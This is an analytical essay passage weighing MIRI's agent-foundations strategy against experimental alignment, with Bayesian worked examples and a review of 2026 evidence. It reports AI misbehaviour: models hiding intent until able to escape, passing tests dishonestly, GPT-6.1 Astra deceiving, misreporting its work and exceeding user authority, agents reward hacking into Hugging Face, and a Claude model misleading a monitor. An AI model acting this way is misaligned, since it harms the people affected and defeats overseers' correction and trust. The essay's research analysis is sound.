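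### Ngo's momentum and fitness

Dewey assumed for the sake of argument that the theory might exist. Ngo questioned that assumption in a September 2018 post called "Realism about rationality". He distrusted a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness", as quoted in *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki.

An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity:

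$$p = mv$$

The formula works for a planet or a tennis ball, regardless of the object's other properties. An animal's fitness, roughly its expected number of surviving offspring, depends on almost everything about its body and surroundings. Thick fur, for example, raises fitness in the Arctic and lowers it in the Sahara. Biologists can say true and important things about fitness in general, but they have no short formula for calculating it from an animal's anatomy. If intelligence is like fitness, there may be no precise theory for MIRI to find.

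Others had similar doubts. Taylor's 2017 summary of Christiano's views included the intuition that the details of good reasoning are probably "messy". In November 2018, Charlie Steiner commented on Bensinger's post about MIRI's new directions that any program able to recognise cats would have to be very complicated, and that he doubted any alternative to neural networks could avoid this. This directly challenged MIRI's hope of finding new foundations whose workings people could understand. The failure of the 2017 programme fits Steiner's view, but it is only weak evidence for it because MIRI never found out why the programme failed.

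Demski replied, also in 2018, that he didn't believe in "a true rationality out there in the world" either. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about the things people use words like "agency" to describe, and safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while that confusion remained. This is a good defense of deconfusion, because a biologist can accept that fitness has no formula and still be much less confused about it than anyone was before Darwin.

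Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought that an imprecise theory would be too weak to help. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build two or more levels of abstraction on it, and imprecise if it supports at most one. In their example, a successful precise theory would start with individual preferences and explain trade, then whole markets, and finally inflation and recessions. A theory of ideal reasoning would have to support conclusions about real systems, and then methods for making those systems safe. Shah expected that MIRI's theories would not support both steps.

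Together, Ngo's and Shah's doubts are a problem for MIRI, because the precise theory may not exist and the imprecise one may not be enough. But imprecise theories can be more useful than Shah allowed. Doctors can't calculate the fitness of a tuberculosis bacterium, yet they know from the general idea of natural selection that treatment with one drug will favour resistant strains, so they prescribe several at once. With an equally rough understanding of how training produces goals, developers might know which kinds of training to avoid.

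A more direct reply to Ngo is that a subject always looks messy to people who don't understand it yet. Before Newton, few people would have guessed that one short law covered both falling apples and the Moon. Like MIRI's stories about Faraday and Maxwell, this reply relies on cases that turned out well.

Ngo says his view has since shifted dramatically, over several years, and that he now holds something very close to the position he criticised. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he writes that he is excited about agent foundations as a way to align AGI built from neural networks. His change of mind doesn't affect the strength of his original argument, which was a prediction about what researchers would find. Nobody has yet found a theory of intelligence comparable to Newton's physics, or shown that there can't be one.

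Logical induction supports both sides a little. Garrabrant found one short criterion that implied a dozen properties of good reasoning, which is more than someone who thought reasoning was hopelessly messy would have predicted. But by 2020 Ngo thought the real disagreement was over how much people can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the AGIs they actually have to worry about. Garrabrant's theorems mostly concern the long run, so on this question they are better evidence for Ngo's old view.

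### Christiano on learning from experiments

Soares's argument started from the premise that the more powerful an optimizer is, the more precisely people must aim it. Christiano had already questioned this in a passage that Dewey quoted, writing that a system needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they wouldn't approve of it killing them. He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with the right one in the middle of an enormous crater. In this picture, a system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask people what to do and won't manipulate them, and their answers will bring it closer to the centre.

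If that is right, alignment is a much larger target than the comparison to hitting the Moon suggests. But a system could understand human preferences perfectly and still not share them. Soares feared that training would produce a system that pursued something else, and such a system could use its understanding of people to deceive them. Christiano's argument helps only if developers can get a system to act on its best guess about what people want.

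His 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin" concerned how developers might learn to do that. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity may not survive a serious failure by the first AI system able to overpower it. But he thought Yudkowsky had confused this with a different claim, that nobody can learn much about alignment from experiments on earlier systems. His alternative was roughly as follows:

1. Weaker AI systems will show some of the same problems as dangerous ones, and researchers can create others on purpose in the laboratory.
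2. Researchers can try out solutions on these systems, fail, and try again.
3. AI systems will become able to do useful alignment research before they can overpower humanity.
4. People can often check a piece of research more easily than they could have produced it.
5. Each generation of systems can therefore help people align the next.

This addresses the objection about steam engines and burst boilers, since all the mistakes would happen before the one that nobody could survive. But Christiano saw a danger that a company could build AGI without having solved alignment, because nothing forces it to solve the problems it finds in its experiments. He thought this made the institutional problem much harder but had much less effect on the scientific one.

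Theorists have two main replies. The first is that the most dangerous failures may not appear in weak systems, because an AI system that wants to escape human control has no reason to try until it can succeed, and will behave well in the meantime. Dewey had conceded in 2017 that some of these failures wouldn't show up early. But he thought a lack of basic understanding was more likely to cause at least some informative failures in earlier systems than to cause none until the stakes were extreme. AI agents did break into other companies' systems in 2026, well before any AI could overpower humanity.

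The second reply is that experimental proposals look better than MIRI's only because fewer people have examined them. In the 2017 discussion of Dewey's assessment, one reader estimated that Christiano's approach had received at least ten times less public discussion than MIRI's. The reader also asked how an AI system whose overseer forbids a powerful but risky technique could compete with a rival system whose owner allows everything. Christiano said that he wanted safe systems to be competitive but that his approach didn't strictly require it. He accepted the general point about scrutiny, but thought his work was easier to criticise because he was already writing code. He also expected MIRI to run into many of the same problems. For example, Solomonoff's predictor and logical inductors can fail in unfamiliar situations much as neural networks can.

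Ngo's verdict in 2026 was mixed. He thinks Christiano correctly predicted that progress toward superintelligence would be gradual and that companies could come close to AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The second prediction was also part of MIRI's argument.

But Ngo doesn't think Christiano found a defensible research strategy. One of Christiano's main proposals was to combine many copies of a system that safely imitates a person into a more capable one. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that this hides the hard part of the problem in how the copies interact. In practice, Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI worked on training language models with human feedback. Ngo sees very little in that work that somebody who only wanted more capable AI would have done differently. He also thinks Christiano and MIRI both treated an understanding of intelligence mainly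 as a way to build AGI from scratch, and overlooked that people might also use it to align neural networks that companies had built without it.

### Automated alignment researchers

Companies have begun to test the third step of Christiano's argument. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues described AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised the ideas without human help. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI system smarter than themselves. The agents' methods did better than those of human researchers.

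In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Anthropic's AI system Claude ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in other models. They included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. For each one, Claude proposed and tried training methods and data, checked the scores on several public safety tests and tried again. It also had to keep the model's general abilities largely intact.

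Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered. If a model scores s₀ before the extra training and s₁ after it, with 100 as a perfect score, the fraction is

$$\frac{s_1 - s_0}{100 - s_0}$$

On deception, Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also tested ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, and these closed 20%. For a model that started at 60, Claude's method would raise the score to 94, and the researchers' ideas would raise it to 68.

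Claude found methods that worked for all ten failures. But a method might improve the test scores without improving the behaviour behind them, much as the network in the tank parable learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues used tests that Claude hadn't used in its research. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on those tests, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, which simulates long conversations in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour.

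This is strong evidence that AI systems can already do one useful kind of alignment research without anyone first settling what agency is. It is much weaker evidence about smarter-than-human AI. Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures because public tests for them already existed, so somebody had already decided what counts as deception and written questions to detect it. Nobody has a similar test for whether a model would seize power if it were certain of success, and a model able to recognise a test could pass it dishonestly. A model 4.7 times larger than another is also still far from being able to outwit its developers.

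Claude arrived at its methods through repeated testing, while the 28 researchers contributed ideas, so some of the difference between 85% and 20% may reflect how many attempts each side had. This hardly matters to a company that wants safer models, since automation makes repeated trial and error inexpensive, but it matters more to the dispute over deconfusion because the study doesn't show that Claude has better ideas about alignment than people do.

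Soares could accept all of these results, since his argument already allowed for major progress on current systems. But the methods also worked on new tests and larger models, which makes them harder to dismiss than methods that work only on the tests and models used to develop them. If this kind of progress continues as models become more capable, Soares will need to explain more precisely where he expects it to stop. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the greater harm they could do.

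### Dai on overconfidence

Dai criticises MIRI's judgement. In MIRI's earlier years, its leaders expected that MIRI or a very similar group might build the first Friendly AI, and the mission statement it adopted in 2013 still allowed for this "as necessary". Dai says he was arguing against the plan as early as 2004. He thought a small team, perhaps with only one philosopher, would face safety problems it couldn't see and might feel ready long before it was. In his view, MIRI was at first too sure that it could solve alignment, and later too sure that nobody could solve it in time. He attributes such mistakes to people in general being very bad at philosophy and strategy and not realising how bad they are.

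A little probability shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose someone was once 90% sure that a small group could solve alignment and is now 90% sure that it can't. The odds have gone from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against, so the evidence must have been

$$\frac{9/1}{1/9} = 81$$

times as likely if the pessimistic view is true. In the earlier calculation about fifteen independent attempts, their failure was only about four times as likely on the pessimistic view. Evidence of that strength would reduce 90% confidence to about 69%. Someone who has moved much further than that either had other evidence or was too confident at one end or the other.

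MIRI did have other evidence. Its leaders came to expect AGI sooner, which lowers the chance of solving alignment in time even if the problem is no harder than before. The first half of the charge also fits the MIRI of 2013 better than the more guarded MIRI of 2018. The second half is harder to answer, because the failure of a few small research programmes can't justify much confidence that people of today's intelligence shouldn't even try to solve alignment.

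Some people defend MIRI's early plan because its first step was to solve the theory, and when the researchers couldn't, they stopped without having built anything dangerous. Dai replies that if they had believed they had succeeded, they would have gone on to build an extremely powerful AI system, trusting philosophical judgements that few people could check.

That reply damages the case for the deconfusion-first strategy, which depends on researchers being able to tell when they are no longer confused. But it also damages the case for proceeding by experiment. If people are as bad at philosophy as Dai believes, the developers who write tests for deception and decide when a model has passed enough of them are likely to make the same kind of mistake. Dai seems to agree, since he cites his doubts about human judgement as his reason both for criticising MIRI's plan and for refusing to invest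 in Anthropic.

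## What the failure shows and what would settle the dispute

Dai thinks MIRI's leaders swung from one overconfident position to another. Whether they did depends on how much the failure of their research should have changed anyone's mind. That differs for each of the claims behind the strategy, and it also depends on how likely people thought failure was beforehand.

### A worked example

Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses is true:

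- **A:** alignment requires clear concepts of agency, and a group like MIRI could find them in time.
- **B:** alignment requires those concepts, but such a group couldn't find them in time.
- **C:** alignment doesn't require them.

The necessity claim is true under both A and B, so its probability is the sum of theirs. Let F be the event that the group gives up without having found the concepts. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis H:

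$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{P(H)\,P(F \mid H)}{P(A)\,P(F \mid A) + P(B)\,P(F \mid B) + P(C)\,P(F \mid C)}$$

Suppose two people are both 70% sure that the concepts are necessary. The doubter thinks MIRI will probably fail to find them, and the optimist thinks it will probably succeed. The numbers below are invented.

| | Doubter: before | Chance of failure | Doubter: after | Optimist: before | Chance of failure | Optimist: after |
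|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed and reachable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.247 |
| B: needed, out of reach | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.196 |
| C: not needed | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.557 |
| Necessity claim (A + B) | 0.70 | | 0.66 | 0.70 | | 0.44 |

Learning the same fact lowers the doubter's belief in necessity from 0.70 to 0.66 and the optimist's to 0.44, so the optimist now thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

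The reason is that the doubter expected failure whether or not the concepts were necessary. The doubter put the chance of failure at about 76% if they were, averaging over A and B, and at 90% if they weren't. The optimist put it at only 31% if the concepts were necessary, so for the optimist C explained the failure much better. Failure therefore lowers confidence in the necessity claim more among people who expected success.

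If someone expected MIRI's research to fail whether or not deconfusion was necessary, the failure is little evidence about whether it was. Pessimists may seem to benefit from this, because the failure hardly counts against their belief that deconfusion is necessary, but it doesn't support that belief either.

Under hypothesis C, alignment doesn't need MIRI's concepts, but MIRI still has a 0.90 chance of failing, because it was looking for the concepts themselves, and these could be very hard to find even if nobody needs them. If Ngo's old suspicion was right and intelligence has no neat theory, they may not exist. Someone could argue instead that in a world where alignment is easy, the whole subject is simpler and MIRI would have got further. If they lower the 0.90 to 0.60 for that reason, MIRI's failure raises their belief in necessity from 0.70 to about 0.75. So two people can disagree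 about whether the failure should raise or lower belief in necessity, although the case for 0.90 seems better.

The research looks less tractable under either set of numbers. Assuming the concepts are necessary, the doubter's probability that MIRI could reach them falls from 43% to 28%, and the optimist's falls from 86% to 56%. MIRI's leaders were therefore right to lose more confidence in their research than in the argument for doing it.

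### MIRI's hopes of 2018

In 2018 Nate Soares gave no probability of success, but he called success in time "very possible" and told recruits that conditions were "just right for humanity to substantially deconfuse itself". He also wrote that MIRI's goal had always seemed difficult. Anna Salamon, whom he quoted, thought MIRI seemed to have "a fighting chance".

These phrases could mean anything from about 20% to 60%. The doubter in the example gave MIRI a 24% chance of success if the concepts were necessary, and the optimist gave it 69%. If Soares's hopes amounted to an even chance, and the chance of failure under C stayed at 0.90, someone who began 70% sure of the necessity claim would end up about 56% sure.

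But Soares was surely more than 70% sure of it. If he began at 95%, the same evidence changes his odds from 19 to 1 to

$$\frac{19}{1} \times \frac{0.50}{0.90} \approx 10.6$$

to 1, which is still a probability of about 91%. So his keeping the argument after losing hope in the research wasn't stubbornness. The trouble is with the 95%. It came from the reasoning about evolution, optimization and aim that he gave in 2018, and the failed programme provides no new support for that reasoning. A reader who found it unconvincing then has no better reason to accept it now.

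Outsiders should also allow for the possibility that MIRI did the work badly, which Soares named as one of three possible causes. If there is an even chance that mistakes in execution would have made the programme fail whatever the truth about agency, the optimist's estimates of the chance of failure rise from 0.20, 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.60, 0.975 and 0.95. The optimist's belief in necessity then falls from 0.70 to 0.62 rather than to 0.44.

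Because the research was secret, an outsider can't tell whether an even chance is too high or too low. MIRI's leaders know what their staff tried and may have good reasons for blaming the theory, the domain or themselves, but they have never published those reasons. The failure should therefore be stronger evidence for people inside MIRI than for people outside it. Looking at the whole field doesn't help much either, because so few people had tried and many of them shared the same assumptions.

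The programme also lasted only about four years. If the concepts would take twenty years to find, almost every four-year attempt would look like a failure. MIRI stopped partly because progress was too slow for its deadline, so the failure is evidence about what its researchers could do in the time they thought they had, but only weak evidence about what they could ever do.

### Necessity and the safety record of 2026

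The AI systems that companies are building without the concepts might provide better evidence about the necessity claim. If developers can keep making these systems safer as capabilities grow, the claim looks weaker. Each side can find some support in the record of 2026.

The critics' best example is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits set for it or take actions that are hard to reverse. Outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, also tested it before release.

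A low risk of catastrophe doesn't have to come from good aims, however. Roughly,

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{misaligned})$$

If a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe before anyone stops it if it is misaligned, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. If a much more capable model has the same chance of misalignment but could defeat its developers' safeguards half the time, the risk is 5%, although its developers are no worse at alignment.

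Anthropic relies on both factors. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and that it could often limit the harm if they were misaligned. These arguments depend on the weakness of present models and will stop holding as models improve. Anthropic also argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training, the particular training it used, and the results of its alignment tests. Only arguments of the second kind could carry over to a smarter-than-human system.

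Anthropic says the main ways it might be wrong are that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Soares gave similar reasons for distrusting tests. Anthropic had also just raised the rating from "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it did so because of uncertainty after recent incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. This was sensible, and it shows that Anthropic doesn't entirely trust arguments of this kind when judging how much risk there is.

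In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, having planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, though it was better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI still has to investigate what made the new model worse.

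OpenAI's tests found the problem and the company didn't release Astra, which someone who believes in learning by experiment can count as a success. But OpenAI had also built Astra's predecessor, using much of the same experience, and Astra was both more capable and less well behaved. So having a more capable model and a record of past mistakes doesn't automatically lead to progress on alignment.

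The most serious failure was the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI at first understood it mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists contributing problems that include reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend), difficult tasks that offered no safe way to give up, and gaps in the safeguards on internal tests.

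Commentators disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks OpenAI wrongly treats it as mostly prosaic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook case of what alignment theorists had predicted. In that account, early language models seemed harmless because they mostly imitated human writing. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, had argued that this would be temporary, because companies would later train models to succeed at long tasks and that training would give the models goals based on success.

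If that is right, thinking carefully about goals helped people foresee the kind of failure that occurred, which supports Soares's view that such thinking is useful. But they used concepts they already had, and didn't need to solve the five-and-ten problem or define embedded agency to predict that a system trained hard for success might cheat. The prediction is better evidence for the value of rough conceptual work than for that of the precise mathematics MIRI hoped would follow.

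### Would better concepts have prevented these failures?

Ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its own Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An error in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic (2026) believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Computer security staff already know how to isolate a test, and a developer doesn't need a theory of agency to give a model a safe way to give up on an impossible task.

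Reward hacking is a harder case, because researchers had understood the idea for years. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues described a program that exploits a glitch in a video game, and a decade later companies were still training models that did the same sort of thing with much higher stakes. A clear general idea evidently wasn't enough, because developers also needed to know which tasks and rewards would teach a model to cheat, and how badly. They might have learned this from a precise theory of how training shapes goals. Merely being less confused about optimization would probably have helped less, which is a problem for the modest version of the necessity claim that Rice and Manheim found most defensible.

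OpenAI's difficulty with Astra comes closest to a problem MIRI had worked on. MIRI's 2016 agenda included mild optimization, which means getting a system to stop at good enough. An agent that pushes through every obstacle to finish a task has no such stopping point. A solution that applied to neural networks might have spared Jain such a sharp trade-off. However, MIRI's agenda got nowhere near one, and a company can reduce the problem without it. Opus 5.5, for example, stays within its limits better than recent models and is also more capable than its predecessor.

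The investigation of Anthropic's incidents turned up a more conceptual difficulty. Anthropic first said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation because the explanation relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A closer look showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In the most worrying case, clearer evidence didn't much change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous. The question of whether that model believed it was in a simulation may be confused in the way Soares meant. People have a rough idea of what it is for a person to believe something while ignoring evidence, but nobody knows how far that idea applies to a network.

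Anthropic still made progress without answering it, as Christiano would have hoped. Its researchers changed the evidence shown to the models, reran them from the same point, and examined their internal activity. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and newer models did so about 30% of the time. The researchers also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

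It is also unfinished. Anthropic found no single root cause and called the subject "unsettled science", and its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad, so such behaviour seems to have been rare. But if a developer can't explain a failure, it doesn't know whether the failure will stay rare in a more capable model.

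These incidents are better evidence that companies took too few precautions than that they lacked a concept. They are relevant to smarter-than-human AI mostly because of the problems those precautions wouldn't have fixed. Testing a reckless model in an isolated environment can contain it only as long as it can't get out.

### Results that would move each side on necessity

Successful predictions would be harder for MIRI's leaders to dismiss as evidence against their view than good behaviour by one more model, since they already expect present methods to go on working for a while. Before training a much more capable model, a company could publish how often it expected the model to exceed its authority in situations nobody had yet tested. Outsiders would then write the tests. If the forecasts proved accurate over several generations of models, developers would have shown that they understood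 something about how training shapes behaviour, even without a theory of agency.

A second kind of experiment would look for hidden goals. One team trains models with secret aims, and another, which doesn't know what they are, tries to find them. The results would be especially informative if the models were better than the auditors at most intellectual tasks. Even a perfect record would need to be long, though. If auditors find the hidden goal in all n models, they can be 95% confident only that their true rate of missing one is below p, where

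$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 successes, they might still miss one goal in ten. They would need about 3,000 successes to show that they miss fewer than one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that a goal someone planted on purpose is as easy to find as one that arose by accident. So such experiments could weaken the necessity claim a good deal without justifying confidence in a system where a mistake would be unacceptable.

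Critics should move toward MIRI's view if the same failures keep coming back. Suppose developers trained a model not to deceive its users, the fix passed new tests, and the next model deceived users in a way the tests missed. If this happened over three or four generations and nobody could explain it even with full access to the models, experiments would look like a poor substitute for understanding. If each failure instead stayed fixed as models grew, that would support Christiano. So far there are only a few cases to go on. Astra counts in MIRI's favour, while Opus 5.5 and the methods that Claude found in Anthropic's automated study count against it.

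MIRI's staff accept that evidence of this kind should matter. In the discussion under the January 2024 update, one reader argued that if MIRI turned out to be wrong that genuine progress on alignment is very hard, people should trust its other views less and put more trust in the organisations that had judged the matter better. A MIRI employee agreed and added that Soares might be less surprised by a breakthrough than Yudkowsky. Malo Bourgon, who wrote the update for MIRI, said MIRI should simply "ditch the failed belief" if one of its characteristic views proved false.

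Nobody at MIRI has said which results would count as genuine progress. Soares's doubts are about what happens once a system reasons about the real world in some important sense that he couldn't define. Today's agents write software, search the internet and attack real computers. If they already reason about the real world in his sense, the problems he feared should have begun, and researchers can study them. If they don't, he should tell critics how to recognise the systems that will. Otherwise, any amount of good behaviour can be attributed to the models not being dangerous enough yet.

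### What would count as progress on the concepts

The dispute over tractability has a similar defect, because the two sides haven't agreed on what would count as success. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", but MIRI didn't publish a list of those feats. With such a list, outsiders could have checked in 2020 which ones MIRI had managed, and whether it had failed at the early steps or only at the last.

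His one clear standard was that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem. So a theorist could make progress without solving the problem, by stating it clearly enough that other people could tell whether a proposed solution worked. For example, a definition of reasoning about the real world should make clear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest counts and a chessboard doesn't.

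To check whether such a definition provides more than a feeling of clarity, two groups of researchers who haven't talked to each other could each decide which of the same twenty trained networks it covers. If they agree on nineteen, people other than the inventor can use the concept, as Soares thought deconfusion should allow. If they agree on eleven, that is barely better than the ten expected by chance if each group had said yes to half of the networks. The test would catch a concept that only its author can use, but it wouldn't show that the definition matters for safety.

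A more demanding test would answer Dewey's complaint that he couldn't find a case where MIRI's kind of theory had predicted or fixed a problem in a real system. A theorist would use a theory of goals to predict that one training method would produce an agent that exceeds its authority and another wouldn't, in a case where engineers expected no difference. If several such predictions turned out to be right, even Dewey's reviewers would have to take the theory seriously. The theorist could pass this test without having solved alignment.

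Mathematical results fall somewhere in between. Logical induction met a high standard as mathematics, but the next result should also make it easier to draw conclusions about the systems people train. If agent foundations keeps producing elegant theorems but none of them makes the next problem easier or applies to a neural network, that will count against the field, even though each theorem succeeds as mathematics.

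The failure of MIRI's secret programme isn't enough reason for a hopeful theorist to give up, for the reasons already given. A public effort would be much more informative. It would need several groups with different starting assumptions, about ten years of funding, and AI systems to help with proofs. If the groups all worked on questions they had named in advance and could answer none of them, hypothesis A would lose far more credibility than it did in 2020. Great conceptual advances do sometimes look like nothing until they succeed, as the reader who compared alignment to the search for the ether might reply, but anyone who uses this to explain away every year without results makes the tractability claim impossible to test.

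### AGI in 2030 or in 2050

The timing claim is the hardest to judge. MIRI's researchers mostly share a view of the danger, yet they gave dates decades apart in their 2023 poll. In the January 2024 update, Bourgon said AGI might be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more. The date that matters for alignment is when somebody builds a system that people can't stop if it goes wrong, and a system could meet the poll's definition of AGI without being able to overpower humanity.

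It is easier to see why the date matters by comparing an early one, 2030, with a late one, 2050. From the autumn of 2026 these leave about three years and 23 years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that conceptual progress is as serial as Soares thought. Researchers need six insights in order, and each takes four years on average, with the waiting times varying at random. The chance of having all six after t years is then

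$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t}{4}$$

The chance of finishing the theory in time is about 1 in 7,700 if the deadline is 2030 and about 51% if it is 2050, even though the research is the same and the researchers are equally good in both cases.

Someone who thinks 2030 is more likely shouldn't necessarily abandon the work. If there is a 70% chance of AGI in 2030 and a 30% chance of it in 2050, the overall chance of success is

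$$0.70 \times 0.0001 + 0.30 \times 0.51 \approx 0.15$$

Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that AGI arrives late. A funder with these beliefs could reasonably pay for long-term foundational work while putting more money into measures for the next three years. MIRI may still be right to leave the foundational work to others, since an organisation that has concluded it is best at something else needn't cover every possibility. But expecting AGI soon is a weaker argument against the research than it appears, unless the expectation is close to certainty.

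The two dates also favour different research. With 23 years, it makes sense to train students, follow ideas with no obvious use, and give researchers time to find out which of their questions were badly chosen. With three years, theorists would do better to state their problems clearly enough for an AI system, or people working during a halt, to continue the work. They could also look for partial results that help with existing networks. A three-year project to find the complete foundations of agency would give up the benefits of patience and still be unlikely to finish.

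AI systems may speed up the research, but in the example, researchers would need an insight about every six months to have an even chance by 2030, which is about seven and a half times their assumed pace. AI systems would also speed up AI development. If they made both kinds of work twice as fast from now on, the 23 years would shrink to eleven and a half and each insight would take two years instead of four, so the chance of success would still be 51%. Theorists gain only if AI helps them more than it helps the people building AGI, and it is easy to imagine the opposite, since programming tasks are easier to check than philosophical ones.

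Anthropic already measures how much AI speeds up its own development. Its system card for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in that pace because of AI, and outside testing supported this. The card also reported that the model was still far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. If a company does report such a doubling, people who had been planning for 2050 should plan for a shorter timeline. If several more years pass without one, MIRI's main practical reason for leaving agent foundations will look weaker.

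Nobody measures the corresponding figure for conceptual work on alignment, and Demski's favourable impression of AI help is no substitute for doing so. Theorists could start by naming questions in advance, then recording how long each took to settle and whether they used AI. Within two or three years, these records would give a better idea of which kind of research is speeding up faster.
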